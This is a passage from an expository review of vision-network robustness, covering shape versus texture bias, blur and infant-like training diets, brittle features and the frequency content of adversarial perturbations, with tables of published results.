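Their alternative is to remove one kind of information at a time and see how much accuracy remains. They used 50 pictures from each of the same 16 categories. They removed global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 by 6 grid to remove local shape as well. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so strong edges stay fairly sharp. They also converted pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons.

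| Observer | Accuracy kept without global shape | Without local shape | With reduced texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. EfficientNet also had modern training but scored low, so such training doesn't always help.

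These results are compatible with a strong preference for texture, because the cue-conflict experiment measures which cue wins when they disagree, while the suppression test measures how much accuracy falls when one cue is missing and the others still point to the right answer. Suppose a classifier gives 3 points to the class that matches the texture, 2 points to the class that matches the shape, and at most 1 point to any other class. It labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" by 3 points to 2, and it follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0. When the texture is removed from an ordinary cat image, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other class gets at most 1, so the classifier loses no accuracy.

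Most of the pictures in the suppression test were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. They probably contained plenty of overlapping evidence, so losing any single cue would do less harm.

The test also can't show that local shape matters more than texture, because it removed much more local shape than texture. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter, with almost the same settings as in the main test, left 49 percent of the high-frequency energy and 55 percent of the local variation in brightness. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18 percent on their combined measure of shape. If the filter had removed most of the texture, the basic ResNet-50 might have lost far more than a fifth of its accuracy.

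Shuffling also adds false edges. Swapping the two halves of the row [12, 8, 6, 2] gives [6, 2, 12, 8], whose largest step is 10, compared with 4 in the original. A 3 by 3 grid has four internal lines where such edges can appear, and a 6 by 6 grid has ten. The fall from 83 to 28 percent may therefore come partly from the added edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also point out that some modern training methods cut out or rearrange parts of pictures. A network trained that way may do well on shuffled pictures because it has seen similar ones.

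Comparing people with networks is safer, because both were tested on the same pictures. People lost 2 percent of their accuracy when the texture was reduced, and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 percent. Unfamiliarity with smoothed pictures may explain some of this gap. Even so, the gap agrees with the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that such networks depend on texture more than people do.

### Texture and fine detail

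Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same across a region. Such a pattern can occur at any scale, so the distinction between texture and shape is not the same as the one between high and low frequencies. Burgert and colleagues tie texture more closely to high frequencies by including high-frequency variation in their definition.

A picture with a dark left half and a bright right half has one outline and no texture. Its Fourier transform contains waves at 1, 3, 5, 7 cycles per image and so on, with amplitudes proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. The wave at 1 cycle holds 81 percent of the energy, and the finer waves make the edge sharp. A picture of eight soft, evenly spaced stripes is all texture, and its energy is concentrated at 8 cycles. A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 10 cycles would blur the outline in the first picture but leave the stripes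 in the second untouched.

Training can make a network rely more on both shape and fine detail. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in ImageNet with the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Training a ResNet-50 on these images raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 percent. Its ImageNet-C error score fell from 79.8 to 71.2 on Gaussian noise but rose from 74.7 to 88.8 on out-of-focus blur. The researchers suggest that the paintings contained unusually strong fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. Training on both the painted and the original pictures avoided this problem and lowered the average error score from 76.7 to 69.3.

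### Blurring the test pictures

Blur can nevertheless increase shape bias, because it usually damages texture more than an object's overall form. Wolff and colleagues used this fact to question whether generative training explains the unusually human-like behaviour of Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text. Other researchers had observed this behaviour when they used Imagen as a classifier, and had suggested that its generative training might be the cause. But Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels. Wolff and colleagues applied the same shrinking, or a blur of 2.5 pixels, to the test pictures of a CLIP model that isn't generative.

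| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shrinking the pictures gave CLIP a higher error consistency than Imagen and closed about four fifths of the gap in shape bias, so most of Imagen's advantage does not require generative training. Generative training may still contribute, because the experiment added shrinking to CLIP instead of removing it from Imagen. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tested models that combine generative training with ordinary classification in different proportions. When these models adjusted a conflict picture to make it more probable, some proportions strengthened the shape bias,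 while others moved the picture towards the texture.

Blurring the pictures weakened their texture evidence without changing CLIP itself, so CLIP's answers matched the shape more often. In the points example, reducing texture from 3 points to 1 and shape from 2 points to 1.8 would change the answer from "elephant" to "cat" under the same rule.

Some of the gain in error consistency may also come from CLIP's lower accuracy. The blur brought CLIP's accuracy down to the human level, and two observers can't make all the same mistakes if one makes fewer than the other. Wolff and colleagues also propose that human vision behaves roughly like a low-pass filter at the short exposures in their comparison. When they filtered the pictures according to published measurements of human sensitivity, error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur.

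### Training on blurred pictures

Blurring the training pictures, unlike blurring the test pictures, changes what a network learns. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, note that much of what people see is blurred, especially away from the centre of gaze, while the photographs used to train networks are mostly sharp. They trained eight convolutional architectures on sharp pictures only, on pictures with occasional weak blur, and on an equal mix of blurs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels.

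Units in the networks trained with strong blur responded most to lower spatial frequencies. These networks also had a much higher shape bias, though still below the human level, and were more robust to most ImageNet-C corruptions, including kinds of noise absent from their training. Training with weak blur increased shape bias only slightly.

In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023), Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida found that training on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures made networks tolerate blur about as well as people do, but improved their recognition of overall shape only slightly or not at all. Training on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later, to imitate how babies' vision develops, gave little advantage.

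### Training that imitates infant vision

Babies see less sharply than adults, and with less contrast and colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated all three limits. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter the training pictures, so that each stage of training matched an age. Early pictures were blurred and nearly grey, and lacked any spatial frequencies whose contrast was too low for a baby to see. The pictures gradually became normal during training.

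A normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 percent. One version of the diet raised shape bias to 0.90. A more balanced version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, while the mildest reached 0.70 and gained 2 points. The researchers also trained networks without some of the three limits to find out which was responsible.

| Limits imitated in training | Shape bias |
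|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that contrast matters much more than blur. But the two overlap, because the contrast limit removes the weakest waves, which in photographs are mostly the fine ones. If power falls as 1/f², keeping only waves with at least a hundredth of the power of the 1-cycle wave removes nearly everything above 10 cycles. Unlike blur, the contrast limit keeps strong fine waves and can remove faint coarse ones. It also lasts longer, because human contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than sharpness, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of its duration.

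The network trained on the balanced diet was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under severe noise, blur and bad weather. Against the strongest tested version of projected gradient descent, an attack that changes a picture in many small steps, it was 39 percent accurate, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks of this type but worse on many ordinary corruptions. On severe impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, they were about half as accurate as the network trained on the balanced diet.

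Networks that saw the same alterations in random order had a lower shape bias. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also found an effect of order in networks that learn from video without labels. Its training method, CATDiet, moves from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp images, and trains the network to respond similarly to neighbouring frames. With the colour part alone, the error score on corrupted pictures was 84.8 when training went from grey to colour, 87.3 in random order and 94.1 in reverse order. Combining all three parts reduced it to 72.0.

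Cai and colleagues also trained networks on footage from a child's head-mounted camera, using the diet for the first 30 percent of training and then ordinary training that kept the link between neighbouring frames. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the error score fell by 5.5 to 10.7 points in three of the four networks and hardly changed in the fourth.

The evidence that these networks rely more on shape is weaker. Shape bias rose by 0.1 to 9.3 points and stayed below 50 percent in every network, although Cai and colleagues call it human-like. Their version of the score also counts a picture if any of the three networks compared chose either cue, so it can't be compared directly with the figures from Lu and colleagues. On silhouettes, one network improved from 51.1 to 62.2 percent, while another fell from 54.4 to 41.1 percent even though it had become more robust to corruptions. These tests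 could use only three categories, which makes the results less certain.

### Models trained with language

Training on captions may also encourage networks to use shape, since captions usually name objects and seldom describe their surfaces. In the suppression test, a CLIP transformer kept 76 percent of its accuracy without local shape, the same as people, while an ordinary transformer of the same size kept 64 percent. But two other transformers trained without captions kept 71 and 73 percent, so most of the improvement doesn't require language. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested the idea more directly, on small pictures in which texture and shape conflicted. Standard networks mostly chose the texture, while networks trained with guidance from language chose the shape noticeably more often than standard networks did.

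A network that prefers shape when shape and texture conflict can still be poor at finding shapes. Lu and colleagues tested models on pictures of natural scenes whose parts together form a simple figure. Their most shape-biased network named the figure in 36.2 percent of the pictures. GPT-4o named it in 15.2 percent, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2 percent and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5 percent, though all three are now well behind the best models. The ResNet-50 trained on painted versions of ImageNet named only 14.3 percent of the figures, despite its high shape bias.

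## When is a feature brittle?

A network that recognises dogs by their fur may do as well on ordinary photographs as one that recognises them by their outline. But a small change to the picture that makes the fur look like a cat's without altering the outline may fool only the first network. Researchers call a feature brittle if a small change like this can make it misleading. Many suspect that fine detail, the high-frequency part of an image, is brittle in general. To test that, they need a definition of brittleness that doesn't mention frequency.

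### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the standard definition. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture is. They rescale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all images. If the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when

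average of [ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful when

average of [ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

where Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes to the image x, and the minimum picks the most damaging one. A brittle feature is useful but not robustly useful. The literature calls it a useful, non-robust feature.

Suppose every cat picture contains a faint checkerboard, with pixels alternately 2/255 above and below the surrounding brightness, and every dog picture contains the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 4/255 can lower the light pixels and raise the dark ones by that amount. This turns [+2, −2, +2, −2] into [−2, +2, −2, +2], which is the dog pattern, so the checkerboard is a brittle feature. Suppose instead that the left half of every cat picture is 60/255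 brighter than the right half, and the reverse for dogs. The same attacker can darken the left half and brighten the right half by 4/255 each, but the left half is still 52/255 brighter, so this feature is robust.

These patterns are brittle because of their low amplitude, though, not their high frequency. A checkerboard of amplitude 30/255 would survive the same 26/255 attack, but the attack would reverse a step of only 6/255.

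Whether a feature is brittle also depends on which changes are allowed. If the attacker may shift the picture by one pixel instead, even the strong checkerboard reverses, because every light square lands where a dark one was. The shift hardly changes the large brightness step, but mirroring the picture would reverse it. Calling a feature brittle therefore requires saying which changes it is brittle to. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and describe the features as non-robust under a "human-selected notion of similarity". In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), a later reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that small pixel changes are only a small part of what networks should withstand.

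Protecting a classifier against one kind of change can weaken its protection against another. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) analyses a simple model with one strong feature and many weak ones, in which rotating or shifting the picture can move the strong feature. A classifier that has to work wherever the strong feature appears gives equal weight to all of that feature's possible positions. The more positions there are, the less influence the strong feature has relative to the weak ones, which small pixel changes can reverse.

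One weakness of the definition is that it counts any function as a feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls it vacuous for this reason. For any robust feature, another function matches it on every real image but gives the wrong value on slightly altered copies, so every dataset has brittle features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a more natural case. Combining a robust, useful feature with a useless one that reacts strongly to static produces a feature that is both useful and brittle, although the brittle part adds nothing to its usefulness. In practice, it matters whether networks learn brittle patterns that are themselves helpful, and finding out takes an experiment.

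### Training on mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues designed one in which only brittle features could help:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule (every dog becomes a horse, for example).
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to the new class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the new class. To a person, it still looks like a dog, so the label looks wrong.
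5. Train a second network from scratch on these images, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an L2 norm of 0.5, so they changed a typical pixel value by about 2/255.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

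The fixed rule gives the more striking result. A network that learned the outlines of dogs from those images would label ordinary dogs as horses. The second network got 43.7 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures.

The random version separates brittle features from robust ones less well. When labels are random, a dog's outline has no relation to its new label, so a perturbation that makes the outline even slightly more like a horse's creates a small, real correlation between the outline and the label "horse". Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier that used only features he could prove were robust. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 23.5 percent after training on the random version and 6.81 percent,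 which is below chance, after training on the fixed version. Some of the random version's 63.3 percent therefore comes from robust features, but Goh found no sign that any of the fixed version's 43.7 percent does.

Another suggestion, in Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that the second network copies the first, since the first network's outputs determined every label. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be copying weights. It may be copying features, as they themselves hypothesize.

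Nakkiran went further in his objection, showing that some adversarial perturbations exploit quirks of a single network and contain nothing that helps classify ordinary images. He built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained the same way from different starting weights, still gave the original class. These fooled a fresh network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for an ordinary attack. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the second network got 2.5 percent of ordinary images right, compared with 23.7 percent for the ordinary attack at the same limit of 8/255. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, only that repairing such quirks won't be enough, because other perturbations use patterns that do help with ordinary images.

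Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common the two kinds are. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the average output of four similar networks, as a fraction of the usual difference between images of the two classes. With a limit of 3/255, 39.6 percent of the perturbations had less than a tenth of the usual effect, which suggests that they exploited a quirk of the attacked network. With a limit of 8/255, only 0.2 percent did, so strong attacks mostly use patterns that the networks share. Four networks of the same design might also share a quirk, but the random-label training experiment supports the same conclusion. Perturbations chosen because they did not transfer gave 11.3 percent accuracy, compared with 62.0 percent for ordinary ones.

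How useful brittle features are seems to depend on how a model is trained. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made two versions of Tiny-ImageNet, one meant to hold only robust features and the other only brittle ones. Training with labels on the brittle version gave 64.5 percent of the accuracy that training on the original pictures gave. For a diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from pictures, the figure was only 14.1 percent. On the robust version, the figures were 88.0 and 86.1 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts for a particular way of learning. They had extracted both kinds of features from networks trained with labels, so diffusion models may have brittle features of their own that this test would miss.

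Even training on a "robust" version of a dataset doesn't reliably produce a robust network. Crawford and colleagues made such a version of CIFAR-10 by adjusting images until an adversarially trained network responded to them as it did to the originals. Ordinary training on these images gave 42.2 percent accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7 percent for a normal network. At 8/255 it gave 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training. They found that the new network had gone back to using brittle features. Robust patterns have brittle parts that a network can learn. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had similarly proposed that brittle features respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can interpret.

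Brittle features also help classify medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five medical image datasets. On tissue slides, a network trained only on mislabelled perturbed images got 59.24 percent right, where guessing would give 11 percent. Some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described, because the labels were random. They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on brittle features.

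| Task | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training also did better on corrupted images in two of the other three tasks, but not in detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays. These averages depend on which corruptions the test includes, since adversarial training doesn't help with all of them.

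### The argument from fine detail

None of these experiments sorted features by spatial frequency. The claim that fine detail is brittle usually rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Removing fine detail changes a network's predictions.
2. The network therefore relied on the fine detail.
3. People do not use that detail.
4. Features that people do not use are brittle.

If all four hold, networks that fail on filtered pictures rely on brittle features.

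Wang and colleagues give the most explicit version. They start from their eight CIFAR-10 pictures in which a network's predictions followed the fine detail and not the coarse content, and derive a formal result from two assumptions. The first is that people perceive only the coarse part of an image, x_l, while a network perceives both the coarse and fine parts. The second is that the network's prediction for some image x differs from its prediction for x_l. Their corollary is that the network can't be both accurate and robust on that image if the permitted change ε is larger than the distance between x and x_l.

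By the first assumption, a person gives x and x_l the same label, y. By the second, the network gives them different labels, so at least one of its labels is wrong. If it mislabels x, it isn't accurate. If it mislabels x_l, it isn't robust, because x_l is one of the permitted changes to x.

The result is correct but weak. It concerns a single image, and it would hold even for a network that was perfect on every other image. The condition on ε also limits where the result applies. Suppose the pixels of a picture typically differ from their mean by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the filter removes 5 percent of that energy. A typical pixel then changes by 0.2 × √0.05, or about 0.045. This is more than 11/255, while the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the corollary wouldn't apply to the filtered picture. The proof also has little to do with frequency, because it would work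 for any other operation that changes the prediction but not the label, such as a shift or a change of colour.

Some premises of the general argument are stronger than others. Filtering changes predictions, but mild filtering changes only a minority of them. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) found in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones.

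It is less certain that a changed prediction shows reliance on the removed detail, because a network may fail on filtered pictures only because they are unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues' hand-picked examples are better evidence than a test that only removes detail, because the network also classified those pictures correctly from the fine detail alone.

Wang and colleagues tested only networks, so it is an assumption that people don't use the detail. People can see even the finest detail in CIFAR-10 pictures, which hold at most 16 cycles in each direction, coarse for the human eye. It is more plausible that people don't need the detail, which may well be true of many pictures. In larger pictures, whether the assumption holds depends on the filter's cutoff. People recognise objects mainly by detail between about 28 and 56 cycles per image, so a filter that keeps only the first 30 cycles removes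 most of what they use.

The last premise, that whatever people ignore is brittle, isn't always true. If every picture of a horse had a photographer's bold watermark in one corner, a network could learn to recognise horses by the watermark. People would ignore it, but a change of 4/255 per pixel wouldn't remove it. People can also rely on brittle features. A radiologist, for example, may rely on a hairline crack so faint that a change of that size would erase it.

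There is a better reason to connect fine detail with brittleness, and it doesn't involve people at all. Goh showed that for a linear feature, one that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results,

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε / s

where ε is the size of the permitted change in the norm with p = 2, and s is how much images typically vary along the feature's pattern (with the pattern scaled so that its squared weights add up to 1). Suppose a wave at 1 cycle per image has s = 5 and a usefulness of 0.2. With ε = 0.5, its robust usefulness is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it is robust. A wave at 16 cycles typically has a sixteenth of the amplitude, so s is about 0.31. If it is equally useful, its robust usefulness is 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4, and it is very brittle.

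Fine detail tends to be brittle because it is faint in photographs. When Goh plotted linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, the high-frequency ones were less robust and less useful. No single feature in the plot was both clearly useful and brittle, so he had to add up many brittle ones to get one that was both.

### Coarse features that a small change can overturn

Faint coarse features are brittle too, as we would expect if faintness is the real cause. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes pictures of a vertical or a horizontal line, with a small constant *a* added to every pixel in one class and subtracted in the other. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by overall brightness, the coarsest feature there is. But changing every pixel by slightly more than *a* reverses its answer, and *a* can be arbitrarily small. A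 more flexible classifier that detects the direction of the line is much harder to fool.

A classifier can also become brittle by adding up many weak coarse cues. A 224-pixel picture can be divided into a 16 by 16 grid of blocks, each 14 pixels wide. Suppose that in cat pictures half of the blocks are on average 2/255 brighter than usual and the other half 2/255 darker, with the opposite pattern in dog pictures. Each block also varies by 20/255 from picture to picture, independently of the others. A classifier that uses only one block is right 54 percent of the time. A linear classifier that adds up the evidence from all 256 blocks has 256 times the signal but only 16 times the noise, so its signal is 1.6 times its noise and it is right 94.5 percent of the time.

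An attacker who can change each pixel by 4/255 darkens the blocks that should be bright in a cat picture and brightens those that should be dark. This shifts every average from 2/255 on the cat side to 2/255 on the dog side, and accuracy falls to 5.5 percent. The attack consists of large, faint squares with hardly any fine detail. Real photographs suit this kind of classifier less well, because neighbouring blocks tend to be bright or dark together, so adding them up cancels less noise.

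This is a rough version of a well-known model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which has one strong feature and many weak ones, none of them defined by frequency. Using the weak features raises accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them at once. In a version from *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022), the standard classifier is more than 99 percent accurate on unaltered data but less than 0.2 percent accurate when an attacker can shift each feature by twice its average. The same trade-off appeared in the 2018 paper's linear classifier for handwritten digits, which became more accurate but less robust as it was given more weakly informative pixels.

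A network can be brittle even when the feature it should have learned is both coarse and strong. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 pictures that were either all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10 percent of them. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. After training to 99.9 percent accuracy on its training images, the network failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, it had to change its output sharply between nearly identical pictures.

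### Natural jammers

By definition, a brittle feature helps on average with ordinary pictures, but it can still mislead on some of them, since it may be right only, say, 54 percent of the time. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unaltered pictures that a network gets wrong because of brittle cues. They ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and sorted the pictures by which network was right.

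| Group | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 | 19.57% |

Zhang and colleagues propose that the ordinary network classifies the spurious group correctly because of brittle cues, and misclassifies the jammed group because such cues, which they call natural jammers, outweigh the real evidence. With other designs and strengths of adversarial training, the jammed group made up about 3 to 5 percent of the pictures and the spurious group about 8 to 21 percent.

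They then removed fine detail with a circular low-pass filter and tested the ordinary network again.

| Group | Cutoff in cycles per image | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50 | 100% | 85.1% |
| Jammed | 50 | 0% | 31.8% |
| Spurious | 30 | 100% | 23.7% |

The starting figures are 0 or 100 percent because the groups are defined that way. After filtering, the network classified almost a third of the jammed pictures correctly, which fits the idea that fine detail had misled it.

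Filtering every picture would still be a bad idea. At a cutoff of 50, the filter corrects 31.8 percent of 2,140 pictures, or about 680, but spoils 14.9 percent of the 33,071 that both networks had right, or about 4,900. That is about seven losses for every gain, before counting any losses in the spurious group. To make up the difference, the filter would have to correct more than 43 percent of the uninformative group, a higher rate than for the jammed pictures.

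Filtering only the jammed pictures would work better, but nobody can pick them out without knowing the right answers. Disagreement between the two networks isn't enough to identify them, because the networks also disagree on the spurious ones. When exactly one network is right, it is the ordinary one 70 percent of the time.

The recovery of the jammed pictures is also weaker evidence than it looks. The ordinary network's accuracy starts at 0 on the jammed group and 100 percent on the spurious group, so any change in accuracy has to be a rise in the first and a fall in the second. Many jammed pictures are probably close calls, where almost any small alteration might change the network's answer. Its average confidence was 52 percent on the jammed group and 66 percent on the spurious group. Cropping and enlarging the pictures corrected its answers on some of the jammed ones, and so did painting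 over a border of 2 percent, though neither alteration is aimed at fine detail. Two ordinary networks with different starting weights would also disagree on some pictures. Sorting the pictures with such a pair would show how much of the jammed group is related to adversarial training.

Frequency grafting tests more directly whether the fine detail causes the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues took the detail above 50 cycles from a jammed picture and combined it with the coarse content of a randomly chosen common picture. If the detail were misleading by itself, the network should often have made the same mistake about the combined picture, but it did so in only 0.17 percent of cases. As a check on the method, they also split jammed pictures and recombined their own parts, and the network repeated its mistake 99.9 percent of the time.

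Even the 0.17 percent may be mostly coincidence. With 1,000 classes, about one common picture in a thousand will happen to belong to the class that the network wrongly chose for the jammed picture, and the network will usually choose that class for the common picture anyway.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the coarse structure of its own picture, which they call spectral-spatial locking. The grafting test does rule out the idea that the detail causes the same error in any picture it is added to. But the test was demanding, because both networks had recognised the common pictures, which probably had strong coarse evidence for a different class. Detail that slightly favours the wrong class might change the network's answer in the original picture, where the classes were nearly tied, but not in the new one. Measuring the change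 in the wrong class's probability, or grafting onto pictures where the classes are also nearly tied, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Whether a picture is jammed also depends on how it is cropped and on the network's design. After a crop of 2 percent, 738 of the 2,140 jammed pictures were no longer jammed, and 873 others became jammed. For any two network designs, typically less than 15 percent of the pictures jammed for at least one were jammed for both.

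## Adversarial perturbations and the frequencies they use

An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation to make a network err, whereas a natural jammer misleads the network by accident. Researchers often describe adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. Kihara and colleagues, for example, write that convolutional networks use fine texture as a key cue, which makes them vulnerable to attacks that target small high-frequency components. If this is right, blurring an image should remove the attack, and a network that relied on coarse structure should be hard to fool.

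The view combines three claims:

- Adversarial perturbations consist mainly of fine detail.
- Filtering out fine detail protects a network from attack.
- Networks are vulnerable because they rely on fine detail.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) describe the idea that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency as a misconception and explain how it arose. People can't see the perturbations, so researchers assumed they must be high-frequency. Early defences that blurred or compressed images seemed to confirm this, but most tests of those defences used CIFAR-10, which turned out to be a misleading example.

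### Measuring the spectrum of a perturbation

Most studies of this kind use projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's loss, moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that increases it, and trims any change that exceeds the size limit. Shao and colleagues kept only the perturbations that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They took the Fourier transform of each, squared the amplitudes, and calculated each frequency's share of the total power.

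The shares mean little without a baseline. In a 224-pixel picture, three quarters of the waves up to 112 cycles per image are between 56 and 112 cycles, and only about 0.1 percent are below 3.5. Random static has about the same power in every wave, so summing the power at each frequency makes static look mostly high-frequency, while averaging it gives a flat line. Shao and colleagues say in one part of their paper that they summed the power and in another that they averaged it, so the overall shape of their spectra is hard to interpret. Their comparisons between networks are more reliable, since every network went through the same procedure.

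Perturbations can also be compared with photographs. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations for a normally trained network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They contained much more fine detail than photographs do, but no more than static does. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies and had a spectrum like that of photographs. Yin and colleagues also warned that adversarial perturbations have no single spectrum, because the spectrum depends on how the attacker constructs them.

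### Why the spectrum varies

Which frequencies in a perturbation matter most depends heavily on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues measured how strongly each frequency affected a network's output. In a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, high frequencies had the most effect, and adversarial training shifted the effect towards low frequencies. In networks trained on ImageNet or on TinyImageNet, a smaller version with 64×64-pixel images, low and middle frequencies had the most effect even without adversarial training.

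They also trained networks on pictures with 90 percent of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only about 2 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10 percent on TinyImageNet and 35 percent on ImageNet. But the lowest quarter covers different ranges in these datasets, because the researchers number frequencies within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG does. It reaches about 8 cycles per image on CIFAR-10 and about 56 on ImageNet, where it includes the whole frequency channel that people use to recognise objects.

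*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports that adversarial perturbations for an ordinary ImageNet transformer had less high-frequency content than those for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

Image size alone can't explain which frequencies do the most damage. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) split perturbations into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and added each part to clean images. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and the same 32-by-32-pixel image size. Huang and colleagues propose that an attacker with full access to a network uses whichever frequencies the network is most sensitive to.

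The frequencies an attack uses may also depend on the network's design. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked pictures and then removed their fine detail with low-pass filters. With a very low cutoff, convolutional networks did equally badly on attacked and clean CIFAR-10 pictures. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on the attacked pictures climbed to about 40 percent, because the networks regained useful detail, and then fell to zero as the finer parts of the perturbation returned. Vision transformers did 10 to 20 points worse on attacked pictures than on clean ones even at low cutoffs. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies in transformers.

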